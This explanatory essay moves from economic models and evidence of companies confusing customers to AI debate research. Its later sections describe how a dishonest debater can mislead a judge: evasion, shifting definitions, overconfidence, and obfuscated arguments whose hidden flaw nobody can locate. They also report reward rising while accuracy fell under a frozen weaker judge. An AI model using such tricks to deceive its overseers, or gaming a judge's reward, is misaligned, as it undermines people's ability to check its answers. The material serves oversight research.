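Even a small departure from the full reset changes the long-run outcome. Suppose a quarter of the non-experts who learn in each cycle become experts for good, perhaps because they get into the habit of checking fees every year. The other values are the same as in the baseline example, with a λ of 1, learning alone and no interest. The company times each reset as though the share of experts would stay the same. Carlin and Manso do not consider this case.

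| Start of cycle | Non-experts | Cycle length |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1.38 |
| Second | 41% | 1.65 |
| Third | 32% | 2.09 |
| Fourth | 25% | 2.93 |

Each reset confuses fewer people than the last. The fourth reset, at the end of the fourth cycle, would cost 1 and bring in at most 0.95 in extra income. A company that overlooked the growing number of experts would still make this reset and lose money. If the company noticed them, it would leave its funds unchanged, and almost everyone would eventually find the best one.

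In this example, any constant rate of carry-over above zero eventually ends the cycle, because each round permanently removes some of the people the company can confuse. A lower rate makes the cycle last longer. If only one learner in twenty stayed an expert, the company could profit from about twenty resets.

New customers could keep the cycle going. The model has a fixed population, but real funds gain young savers and lose old ones. If enough inexperienced investors arrived in each cycle to replace those who had become experts, the share of non-experts would stay the same from cycle to cycle, even if no one forgot what they had learned.

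## Do real markets behave this way?

In Carlin and Manso's model, investors remember what they have learned until the company changes its products. Credit-card customers seem to forget even when nothing changes. In other studies, sellers found new ways to make comparison difficult. Most of this evidence covers either customers learning about a product that stays the same or sellers changing what they offer, but not both.

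### Learning from credit-card fees

*Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) followed about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank every month from January 2002 to December 2004. It looked at three fees that a careful customer can often avoid: $30 or $35 for paying late, a similar amount for exceeding the credit limit, and 3 per cent, with a minimum of $5, for withdrawing cash. A new customer paid about $14 a month in these fees.

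The table gives the share of accounts that paid each fee in a given month, after adjusting for spending, credit scores and lasting differences between customers.

| Fee | New account | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash withdrawal | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Over the limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

Customers with high incomes learned more than twice as fast as those with low incomes, and speed also varied with age. For late fees, middle-aged customers took about six months to get halfway through their improvement, older customers took eight months and younger customers took a year. If the unit of time is a year, these half-lives correspond to a λ of about 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7 when investors learn alone, so Carlin and Manso's illustrative value of 1 is plausible for this kind of learning.

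Agarwal and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing customers who had paid a fee some months earlier with the average customer whose account was equally old. Customers who had paid a late fee the month before were 40 per cent less likely than average to pay one now. After a year that difference had almost disappeared. After two years they were about 20 per cent more likely than average to pay a fee, because some people are more prone to fees than others. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the effect of paying a fee fades by 10 to 20 per cent a month, which would leave between 7 and 28 per cent of it after a year.

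Agarwal and colleagues compare paying a fee to getting a speeding ticket, which makes a driver careful for a few weeks. Fees still fall over the life of an account because people learn more than they forget. How much people learn varies a lot between markets. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on video rentals, in which a fine for a late return made another one only 8.8 per cent less likely on the next visit, and research on American drug insurance, in which customers cut their overspending by about 55 per cent in their second year.

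Other explanations for the card results fit less well. Credit scores showed no trend as accounts aged, which counts against the idea that new customers are short of money and recover later. Even customers who had paid a fee in each of the past six months were only 2 per cent less likely to use the card the next month, so the results are hard to explain by people abandoning cards after paying fees. Customers who had just paid a late fee were especially likely to pay the next bill more than two weeks early, which suggests that they had become more attentive. But Agarwal and colleagues could not observe what customers knew and did not run an experiment, so they call their findings suggestive correlations.

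Carlin and Manso's model leaves out forgetting, but it can be added to their baseline example, in which investors learn alone, λ is 1 and there is no interest. Suppose informed non-experts forget at half the rate at which uninformed ones learn. Even if the company never changed its products, a third of non-experts would be uninformed in the long run. Because forgetting would keep some customers confused, the company's best cycle would lengthen from 1.38 to about 2.6, and it would pay for about half as many resets. The average uninformed share would fall from 27 to 25 per cent. Lasting confusion among customers is therefore not enough to show that a company keeps confusing them.

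### Customers who automate and customers who don't

In *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) studied about 243,000 British cards opened with five issuers in 2013 and 2014. They found a similar decline, with late fees falling sharply over the first few months, but all of it came from customers who set up an automatic payment after paying late. Those who kept paying by hand had about a 20 per cent chance of a late fee each month, as high as before their first one. These customers weren't short of money, as they had less debt on average than those who automated.

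In the first version of their paper, Gathergood and colleagues suggested that customers had not learned to avoid late fees. Referees pointed out that setting up an automatic payment could count as learning, so in the revised version they take no position on what counts as learning. The two card studies don't necessarily conflict. Automatic payment was not yet widespread on American cards between 2002 and 2004, and the kind of people who were good at remembering to pay then may now pay automatically.

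An automatic payment solves the problem of forgetting, because the customer no longer has to remember the last fee. But it doesn't prevent the other charges on the card, and a customer who automates only the minimum payment and stops looking at the bill may end up paying more interest.

The average in the British results can also mislead, because late fees declined smoothly across all customers even though one group had almost eliminated them and the other had not improved at all. In Carlin and Manso's model, everyone eventually learns. Customers who never learned would pay the same before and after a reset, so they would provide extra income without any resets and give the company no reason to make one.

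### A price-comparison site and its retailers

Computer parts retailers changed their methods when comparison became easier. The parts search engine Pricewatch listed retailers from cheapest to most expensive. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) collected its listed prices hourly from May 2000 to May 2001 and obtained sales and cost records from a company that ran two of the retail sites. They also describe how retailers responded to Pricewatch's rules.

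At first, Pricewatch ranked retailers by the price of the item alone. Retailers commonly listed a memory module at $1 and then added $40 for shipping at the checkout. Pricewatch responded by requiring all retailers to offer ground shipping on memory modules for no more than $11, and it added a column for shipping charges. Many retailers then charged $11. Others left the column blank or gave a range, and one gave ground-shipping orders lower priority, so they could take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later ranked retailers by the price including shipping. This seemed to work for customers who were happy with ground shipping, but anyone who wanted faster delivery still had to search each site.

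Retailers used other tactics besides shipping. Some made the advertised price so hard to find on their own sites that Ellison and Ellison never found it. Pricewatch added a "buy now" button to take customers straight to the product. Other retailers sold their cheapest module on poor terms, such as no warranty and a 20 per cent charge on returns. Retailers also very often advertised a poor module at a low price and then steered the buyer towards a better one. One shop's order page opened with several upgrades already selected, which the buyer had to find and deselect.

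The cheap modules were effective at attracting customers. For one type of module, a 1 per cent rise in the price of the low-quality version cut a site's sales of it by roughly a quarter. Falling from first to seventh on Pricewatch's list cut those sales by 83 per cent. It also cut the site's sales of medium-quality modules by 66 per cent and high-quality ones by 51 per cent, although the list ranked retailers only by their cheapest offer.

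This suggests that many buyers looked at a few sites near the top of the list and never learned the other prices. Ellison and Ellison checked this by comparing the company's two sites, which sold identical products. If buyers had known every price, the sites' rankings for cheap modules should not have affected where they bought the better ones. But buyers of better modules were more likely to choose whichever site ranked higher for the cheap ones.

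The company's average markup on memory modules was about 12 per cent, while a simple pricing rule would give 3 to 6 per cent for such price-sensitive demand. Confusion may not explain the whole difference. A price cut on the cheap module mostly attracts bargain hunters, who are less likely to upgrade, so retailers have less reason to undercut each other. That can raise profits even if every buyer correctly predicts all the prices. When one of the company's sites was first on a list of 256MB modules, the low-quality version made up 63 per cent of its sales, compared with 35 per cent when the site was tenth.

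Ellison and Ellison provide good evidence that sellers create new obstacles when comparison becomes easier. The evidence for a repeating cycle is weaker, because they did not count how often tactics changed or follow buyers who learned one trick and then fell for another. Most of the adaptation on the buyers' side came from Pricewatch, which could fix a problem once for everyone, and its fixes lasted. After Pricewatch included shipping in its ranking, retailers could no longer use a high shipping charge to reach the top of the list, but they could still exploit what the ranking ignored, such as quality, warranties and delivery times.

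Software that gathered prices automatically was even easier to fool. When Ellison and Ellison searched for a common memory module on Yahoo's shopping site in 2001, the five lowest prices came from merchants who had got the search engine to read their price as zero, although anyone who opened the page could see the real price.

### Limiting the fees

Sellers do not always replace lost income. The American CARD Act of 2009 limited credit-card fees. In a later paper, Agarwal and different co-authors estimate that these limits saved customers $12.6 billion a year. They found no evidence that banks raised interest charges to compensate, though they could not examine longer-run effects on the industry.

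The law also made banks show customers how much interest they would save by paying off their balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments. This raised the share of customers who made the 36-month payment by just 0.5 percentage points, from a base of 5.7 per cent. In terms of Carlin and Manso's model, a limit on fees reduces *b* − *a*, the extra income from a confused customer, and so makes resets less worthwhile. Better information raises the learning speed but doesn't reduce the extra income from each customer who is still confused.

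### Charging the customers who stay

Carlin and Manso's three-fund story assumes that a company earns more from less attentive customers. Christoffersen and Musto have evidence that fund companies take this into account when they set fees. When customers leave a fund, those who stay are less sensitive to its performance. Christoffersen and Musto found that past departures help explain the fees of funds sold to the public, but not those of institutional funds.

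They also studied retail funds that took in another fund's shareholders through a merger. The newcomers could make a fund's customers more or less sensitive as a group, and the estimated change in sensitivity predicted how the fund changed its fees. Changes in the size of the fund or of its accounts did not explain this result. The merger evidence is more convincing than a comparison between funds because it follows the same fund as its customers change. It supports the assumption that *b* is larger than *a*, but the company in the story goes further by opening a new fund to confuse people who had already learned.

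### Increasingly complex investments

A structured product is an investment whose return follows a fixed formula, often based on share indices. In 2007 the French bank Crédit Agricole sold one called Jayanne 4, which raised more than €2 billion. It credited investors with 5 per cent for each of the first three years. In each of the next five, it credited another 5 per cent only if the worst of four share indices was no lower than at the start. After eight years, investors would get their money back plus either the total of these credits or the average gain on all four indices, whichever was larger. The average used readings taken every six months, and the gain was capped. Investors received 116 per cent of their investment, or about 1.8 per cent a year.

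In *Catering to investors through product complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2016) used software to analyse descriptions of 53,541 structured products sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. They measured complexity by the number of features in the payoff formula, the number of scenarios that could affect the return, and the length of the description. Complexity rose over the period and did not noticeably fall during the financial crisis. More complex products advertised higher best-case returns, earned the banks larger markups and performed worse. Savings banks, which mainly serve low-income households, offered more complex products than commercial banks did.

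Obfuscation seems to be outpacing learning in this market, but Carlin and Manso's model does not predict rising complexity, because each reset restores the same amount of confusion. Complexity might have risen because buyers had learned to understand the simpler formulas, but Célérier and Vallée did not measure what buyers knew. They attribute the rise to banks using complexity to advertise high returns when interest rates were low.

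Buyers had few chances to learn in any case. The products lasted 4.2 years on average, and with most of them buyers could see the performance only at the end. Each was on sale for about four to eight weeks, so by then the bank was selling something else. In Carlin and Manso's model, learning this slow would make resets rare. But a bank that replaces its products every few weeks anyway pays only the extra cost of making the next formula harder to understand, which may be small.

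A European directive that took effect in 2007 may have encouraged complexity by making distributors disclose their commercial and management fees. Célérier and Vallée suggest that this may have given banks more reason to hide their profits inside the formula, much as Pricewatch's retailers had hidden theirs in shipping charges. They caution that the directive's effect is hard to measure because it coincided with the financial crisis.

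In *Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns*, De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues (2024) studied 43,223 bank-issued structured products in Brazil that matured between 2016 and 2019. On average, complex products returned 3.5 per cent less than simpler ones, after adjusting for the issuer, the distributor, the underlying asset and the date. Investors who had no experience with shares or derivatives when they first bought a structured product bore most of that shortfall.

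This could be a sign of carry-over, since the experience came from other kinds of investment. But people who choose to trade shares may differ from others in ways unrelated to learning, and De Genaro and colleagues did not track whether anyone improved with practice. Experienced investors also bought more often from independent brokers, who appear to screen out poor products, so they could do well by knowing where to buy, without understanding the formula.

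### When complexity is useful

A complex product may give people something they want. Someone saving for retirement might like to gain when shares rise without risking their original investment, and a structured product can offer both. Célérier and Vallée accept that such demand could explain why complexity increased, and why it came with higher risk and higher advertised returns. They think it cannot explain why complexity rose when interest rates were low, or why complex products were more profitable for the banks. The point about profits is less decisive, because a bank might also charge more for a product that meets a need its rivals don't.

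Poor returns do not prove that buyers made a mistake either. Most people lose money on home insurance over their lives and are still glad to have it. Vokata (2022) similarly argues that investors in structured products differ, and that researchers cannot observe how much each investor values a particular feature.

Complexity in company reports can also help or harm the reader. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, sorted company results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved when each company announced its earnings. On several measures of readability, companies with very good or very bad news wrote reports that were harder to read than those from companies with middling news. The differences are small, but they don't fit the idea that managers use complexity only to hide bad results.

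Aghamolla and Smith explain the pattern with a model in which a manager can write a simple report, a complex one full of useful detail, or a complex one full of padding. Every investor can see that a report is complex, but only sophisticated investors can tell detail from padding. Managers with very good news choose detail and those with very bad news choose padding. Complex reports can then raise the share price on average, even though some are meant to obscure bad news. The readability measures don't distinguish between the two kinds of complex report, so they can't show how much of the complexity is obfuscation.

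One defence against obfuscation is to avoid anything complicated. In a 2013 laboratory experiment by Carlin and colleagues, which Aghamolla and Smith describe, participants were significantly less likely to trade under complex conditions, perhaps because they feared that the other side knew more. This caution carries over easily from one product to the next because it doesn't depend on how any of them works. But a cautious investor also turns down complex products that would have been worth buying.

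### The link between price differences and product changes

Carlin and Manso predict that companies will change their products more often and offer more near-duplicates where similar funds charge very different prices. Large price differences suggest that a confused customer pays much more than an informed one, so each reset is worth more to the company. Checking this prediction could test their model more directly.

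In their January 2010 draft, Carlin and Manso wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this. The field studies above don't test it either. Christoffersen and Musto examined the fees of individual funds, Célérier and Vallée measured the complexity of new products, and Ellison and Ellison did not ask whether retailers changed tactics more often where prices varied more.

Carlin and Manso suggest comparing the spread of prices among similar funds with the number of share classes, which are versions of the same fund with different fees. A correlation between the two would be hard to interpret because adding a share class with a different fee increases the spread of prices, so the share classes could be causing the spread rather than the reverse. The number of share classes at a given time also doesn't show how often a company changes them. It would be more informative to record when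 companies open, close and reprice their funds, and whether they do so after many customers have moved to the cheapest one.

Price differences can also be large because customers learn slowly. Carlin and Manso suggest that the spread varies between types of fund because some have less sophisticated customers. But if learning is slow enough, resets are rare in their model. A researcher who found no link between price differences and product changes might therefore have mixed markets where confusion is very profitable with markets where people hardly learn. Separating them would require measuring learning speed independently in each market, using estimates such as the half-lives that Agarwal and colleagues found for card fees.

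## Can a judge learn to see through an obfuscated argument?

Pricewatch stopped several of its retailers' tricks by changing the rules of its list, so shoppers didn't have to learn each trick. In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues took a similar approach to debates between people, looking for a rule to prevent each reliable way a dishonest debater found to mislead the judge.

### Changing the rules to stop each trick

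The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. For each question, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

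At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, partly because the dishonest debater could avoid difficult questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had uneven density. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

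Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with a few short claims and objected to each other's claims. The next round dealt with just one disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This made it harder for a dishonest debater to steer the discussion away from a weak claim.

But short claims made it easier to shift definitions. Explaining an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters is hard, so a dishonest debater could later claim whatever meaning was most convenient. The researchers responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to suit. A dishonest debater then has to either settle every detail in advance, which makes the flaw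 easier to attack, or risk contradictory answers that the opponent can quote. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano suggest in *Debate update* (2020) bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

Another trick was to make claims that were each true but misleading together. The honest debater had to choose one claim to attack and could find nothing wrong with any of them. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything the debaters had claimed. The honest debater could choose to debate that question and explain why the framing was misleading. Asking which answer is better also avoids arguments about whether a vague statement counts as true.

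Overconfidence needed a different remedy. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the overconfident debater does worse on average.

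The researchers thought that cross-examination helped in practice. But they mostly tested the rules among themselves and kept changing them, so their experiments can't show how much each rule improved the judges' accuracy. Still, all these tricks have a recognisable form. A rule against shifting definitions works for questions about icebergs or relativity, and a judge who had learned to notice the trick could spot it in both.

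### A flaw that nobody can find

The rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano illustrate these with a question about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that it is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers like this.

The honest debater argues that RSA-2048 is not prime and offers the test with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime and makes two claims: that it has no prime factor smaller than some number *X*, and that it has none larger. At least one claim must be false. The honest debater knows this but would have to find a factor to know which claim to attack.

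The dishonest debater can split each range again, and after 20 rounds there are more than a million ranges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of this example in which at most two of the ranges contain a factor. Someone who picked a range at random would find a false claim about twice in a million attempts.

The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find. The judge then has two complicated arguments, each with an opponent who says that something is wrong but can't say where. Almost any step the judge checks in either argument will be correct.

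A judge could learn to reject this particular argument. Finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so the honest debater's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano accept this and don't expect the example to be a problem. They were more worried that they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments with no such obvious warning sign for all the physics questions they were studying.

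Their method begins with a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues for this claim and argues that it supports the answer, then defends both parts in the same way. In formal logic, a debater who wants to prove a false conclusion *F* can choose a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and claim:

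1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. The first is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true. Repeating the step for each claim gives four claims, and still exactly one is false. After ten steps there are 1,024 claims, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true.

The debater can produce a new argument by choosing different intermediate claims, without knowing where the flaw is or discovering a new weakness in the judge. The equivalent of the fund company's reset may therefore take very little effort.

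It is less certain how often people can do this outside formal logic. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, one of the researchers replied that they had not tested this systematically. Their examples are evidence that a small group of skilled debaters could not find an easy way to locate the mistakes, but they do not show that nobody could.

### What experience can teach a judge

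Suppose a judge sees 1,000 debates, each of which depends on a long argument. Half of the arguments are sound. Each of the others contains one false step that nobody can find, and nothing else distinguishes them from the sound ones. After each verdict, the judge learns whether the argument was sound.

By the end, the judge knows that half of long arguments are sound, but this doesn't help with the next one. Accepting them all, rejecting them all or tossing a coin would each give the right verdict half the time, as in the first debate. The feedback shows which arguments were wrong, but not which steps made them wrong.

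The judge might still become less overconfident. Under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, ignoring the penalty for length, a judge who is always 90 per cent sure but right only half the time averages −1.74, while one who always says 50 per cent scores −1. The second judge scores higher but is no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

A judge could also learn to distrust long arguments. If nine in ten were unsound, rejecting them all would give the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. But every honest debater who needed a long argument would lose, and training with this judge would discourage true answers that take a long time to justify. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions depend on such arguments.

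Checking a few steps at random helps only if an unsound argument contains many mistakes. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge checks 20 of them and accepts the argument if none of those 20 is wrong. If the judge never misjudges a step and half of the arguments are sound, the results would be as follows.

| False steps in each unsound argument | Chance of finding one | Correct verdicts overall |
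|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 51% |
| 10 | 18% | 59% |
| 100 | 88% | 94% |

Barnes and Christiano similarly think a judge can trust an argument only when random checking would probably reveal a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would hold unless many steps were wrong.

### Looking for other clues

The judge might not need to find the false step if obfuscated arguments differed from honest ones in some other way. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every part being right, but Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics could be much the same. When they began writing out the honest arguments in full, one had about 30 claims before it was half finished. They considered it unreasonable that the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest debater.

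A dishonest debater also doesn't believe the conclusion for the reasons given in the argument. But an honest expert may have reached a conclusion by intuition and then have to write a much longer argument for someone who lacks that intuition. A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious. One of the researchers replied that the expert's reason might be that, after many physics problems, this approach feels messy. That may be a good reason, but it is hard to prove to someone without the same experience.

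Another idea is to test whether the dishonest debater can do what the argument requires. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers letting the honest debater multiply two large primes and give the product to a fresh copy of the opponent. If the copy claims to know which ranges contain a factor, the honest debater, who knows the primes, can expose the mistake.

This works only if the honest debater can create a problem together with its answer, and if the opponent can't tell that problem from the original. For some cryptographic puzzles, producing even one such pair is hard. The copy could also reply that it doesn't know. That reply would be useful evidence only if the judge had reason to think the two problems were equally difficult, and the researchers did not know how to state this assumption in a useful form.

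A commenter on that post was more optimistic about the problem itself. An obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error across many claims without contradicting itself. The commenter thought this might often be hard in a way people could recognise, though it is easy with prime numbers.

### Making the dishonest debater locate the error

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, instead of identifying a false step. Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

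The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a small number of subclaims. An agreed rule determines whether the claim follows from them, for example if all of them are true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
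5. They break up that subclaim in the same way and continue for a fixed number of rounds, *d*. A human then judges the last claim directly.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She receives a small opening reward if her answer matches a random draw made with Bob's opening probability, so her average reward is higher when he agrees with her. In later rounds, she gains if Bob contradicts himself in the direction she predicted. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 80 per cent, but his probabilities for its parts then imply only 50 per cent. Alice gains an average of 0.3 times that round's stakes if she said 80 per cent was too high, and loses the same amount if she said it was too low.

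The stakes grow with each round, and the last round compares Bob's probability with the human's verdict. Bob can gain by misleading for several rounds, but if his error at the end is large enough, he will lose more than he gained.

An invented example shows why obfuscation doesn't help the debater who uses it. Alice makes a false claim and divides it into 20 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 95 per cent, and he expects exactly one subclaim to be false. Suppose there is only one round of splitting, so the human judges whichever subclaim Alice picks.

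If Alice says that 95 per cent is too low, she has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 0.95, so she gains nothing on average. Bob never agreed with her, so she gets no opening reward either, and he has defeated the argument without finding its flaw.

### Why an honest argument also has to be stable

Bob could use the same response against an honest argument. Suppose all 20 subclaims are true and Alice knows it, but Bob still pretends one is false. Alice says his probability for a subclaim is too low, the human confirms that the subclaim is true, and she gains 0.05.

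This may not be enough to deter him. The opening reward depends on a number, *ρ*, which the researchers choose before the debate. With one round and a *ρ* of 4, the reward is 1/4², or 0.0625. An honest Bob would have given Alice that amount, so lying leaves him 0.0125 better off. If she had needed 100 subclaims, he would have lost only 0.01 by lying and ended up 0.0525 better off.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the probability that these errors change the conclusion is never more than *ρ*ε, however the errors depend on each other. For example, suppose the conclusion requires all 20 subclaims to be true, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of being false. The errors can depend on each other so that exactly one subclaim is always false. The conclusion would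 then always change, so the argument is *ρ*-stable only if *ρ* is at least 20.

A conclusion that depends on the balance of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose that two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the rule is to believe the majority. The conclusion would change only if a quarter of the studies in favour, or a sixth of all studies, were wrong. The argument is therefore stable with a *ρ* of 4, however many studies there are.

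If Alice can break a true claim into stable parts and answer all of them, the researchers prove that she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a response that limits her average reward, over the whole set of questions, to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. If both debaters play well enough, Alice does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

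The limit on Alice's reward holds even when she uses an unstable argument, so she can't gain by using one to defend a false answer. But she may also lose when she defends a true answer that has no stable argument. A long mathematical proof can fail because of one false step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check such proofs. For other questions, the protocol makes the rule against long arguments more precise by allowing a long argument if a few mistakes would not overturn it.

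An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error.

### Does the estimator learn?

The proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that resembles learning. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's behaviour can detect a difference larger than an allowed amount, δ, between his probabilities and the truth, the procedure adjusts them to reduce it. The procedure stops when no such test remains, and Alice then can't reliably profit from Bob's remaining errors.

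But nobody can carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment needs the correct answers, and finding them would take an infeasible amount of computation. So the proof shows that a good estimator exists without showing how to train one.

The number of adjustments is at most proportional to 2^*q*/δ², where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. Computing Bob's finished strategy also takes much more computation as *q* grows, because he has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The paper's bound on that computation is proportional to *q*2^(3*q*). Going from 2 subclaims to 10 makes the bound about 84 million times as large, so Alice can use only a few subclaims per round. The example with 20 subclaims illustrates the payoffs but would be impractical under this bound.

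The proof also holds Alice's strategy fixed while constructing Bob's. If Alice changes her strategy, some suitable Bob still exists, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of the old Bob's knowledge would help against the new Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to catch up. This raises his learning speed relative to hers, but they don't calculate how high it would need to be.

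### A test with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both debaters with reinforcement learning. They mainly used a Llama language model with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but also tried versions with three and eight billion. The debates were about long reading passages from the QuALITY dataset. Larger models checked the final claims and labeled the subclaims, so the estimator received the kind of corrections the theory requires, though they were not always accurate.

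Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every five. They trained the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the labels, but its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward remained negative or near zero, and the prover barely changed from its original version.

The debates were often incoherent. In one example from the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout, even though it could read the passage.

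Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can produce. They argue that model size alone doesn't explain it, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. Because the prover hardly changed, the experiment also provides little evidence about what a skilled prover would learn to do.

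The experiment also did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou did not create arguments with known hidden flaws or measure how often the prover obfuscated. They recommend running these tests only after the debaters can learn to make coherent arguments and estimate probabilities well.

### Checking at random

In a later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob doesn't have to learn his strategy. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. If too small a number of mistakes could overturn her conclusion, Bob points this out and she loses immediately. Otherwise he chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the rule that combines the subclaims, and the debate continues with the one he chose.

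Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her conclusion, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers she cites as support must then be false examples, so checking one at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false example. If she instead claims that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single false example could change the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the protocol lets him reject the argument.

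Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. If *ρ* is 4 and there are three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 191 times would give him at least a 95 per cent chance of catching the false answer. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would involve 970,299 final claims.

Bob's chance is the same whether or not he has seen a similar argument before, so Alice gains nothing by inventing a new one. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol makes honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. But it works for the same class of problems, and Alice still loses if her only argument for a true answer is too sensitive to mistakes. The proofs for both protocols also assume that the human judges the final claim correctly.

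Li and colleagues prove that checking can't be made much more efficient if the protocol can only put questions to the human and use the answers. Any reliable method then needs a number of questions roughly proportional to *ρ*^*d*, even with an honest Bob to help. This is a worst-case limit, meaning that for any method that asks too few questions, there is some pattern of errors it will usually miss. A judge who had learned where mistakes tend to occur might need fewer questions for ordinary arguments, but would lose that advantage if debaters began to make arguments with mistakes elsewhere.

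## What do debaters learn when the judge never changes?

A debater facing a frozen judge doesn't need new ways to confuse it, because one that works will keep working. Similarly, the fund company in Carlin and Manso's model would never pay for a reset if its investors never learned. In their baseline example, half of investors would then stay uninformed permanently, and the company would earn an extra 2.5 per unit of time from them. At 3 per cent interest, that income is worth about 83 today. When investors do learn, with λ at 1, the company keeps about 22 after paying for its resets.

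But a debater in training doesn't know at the start what will fool the judge, so it has to search for its first trick. It may also face an opponent that learns to expose that trick. Experiments with frozen judges therefore test whether such an opponent can make up for a judge that doesn't learn.

### Mathematics with a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such an experiment with the most capable models so far. Their debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The debater began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

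In the baseline runs, the judge assessed Alice's solutions without Bob, the critic, arguing against them. Another run had no judge and rewarded Alice whenever her answer matched the ground truth, which gives a rough upper limit for the other methods.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 77.3% |

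Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's. They warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison uses three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with ground truth.

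The baseline and debate runs differed more after the peak. Alice's accuracy then fell in the baseline runs while her reward kept rising, but it stayed level in the debate runs. A developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that maintains its peak accuracy is more useful than it would seem from the two-percentage-point difference alone.

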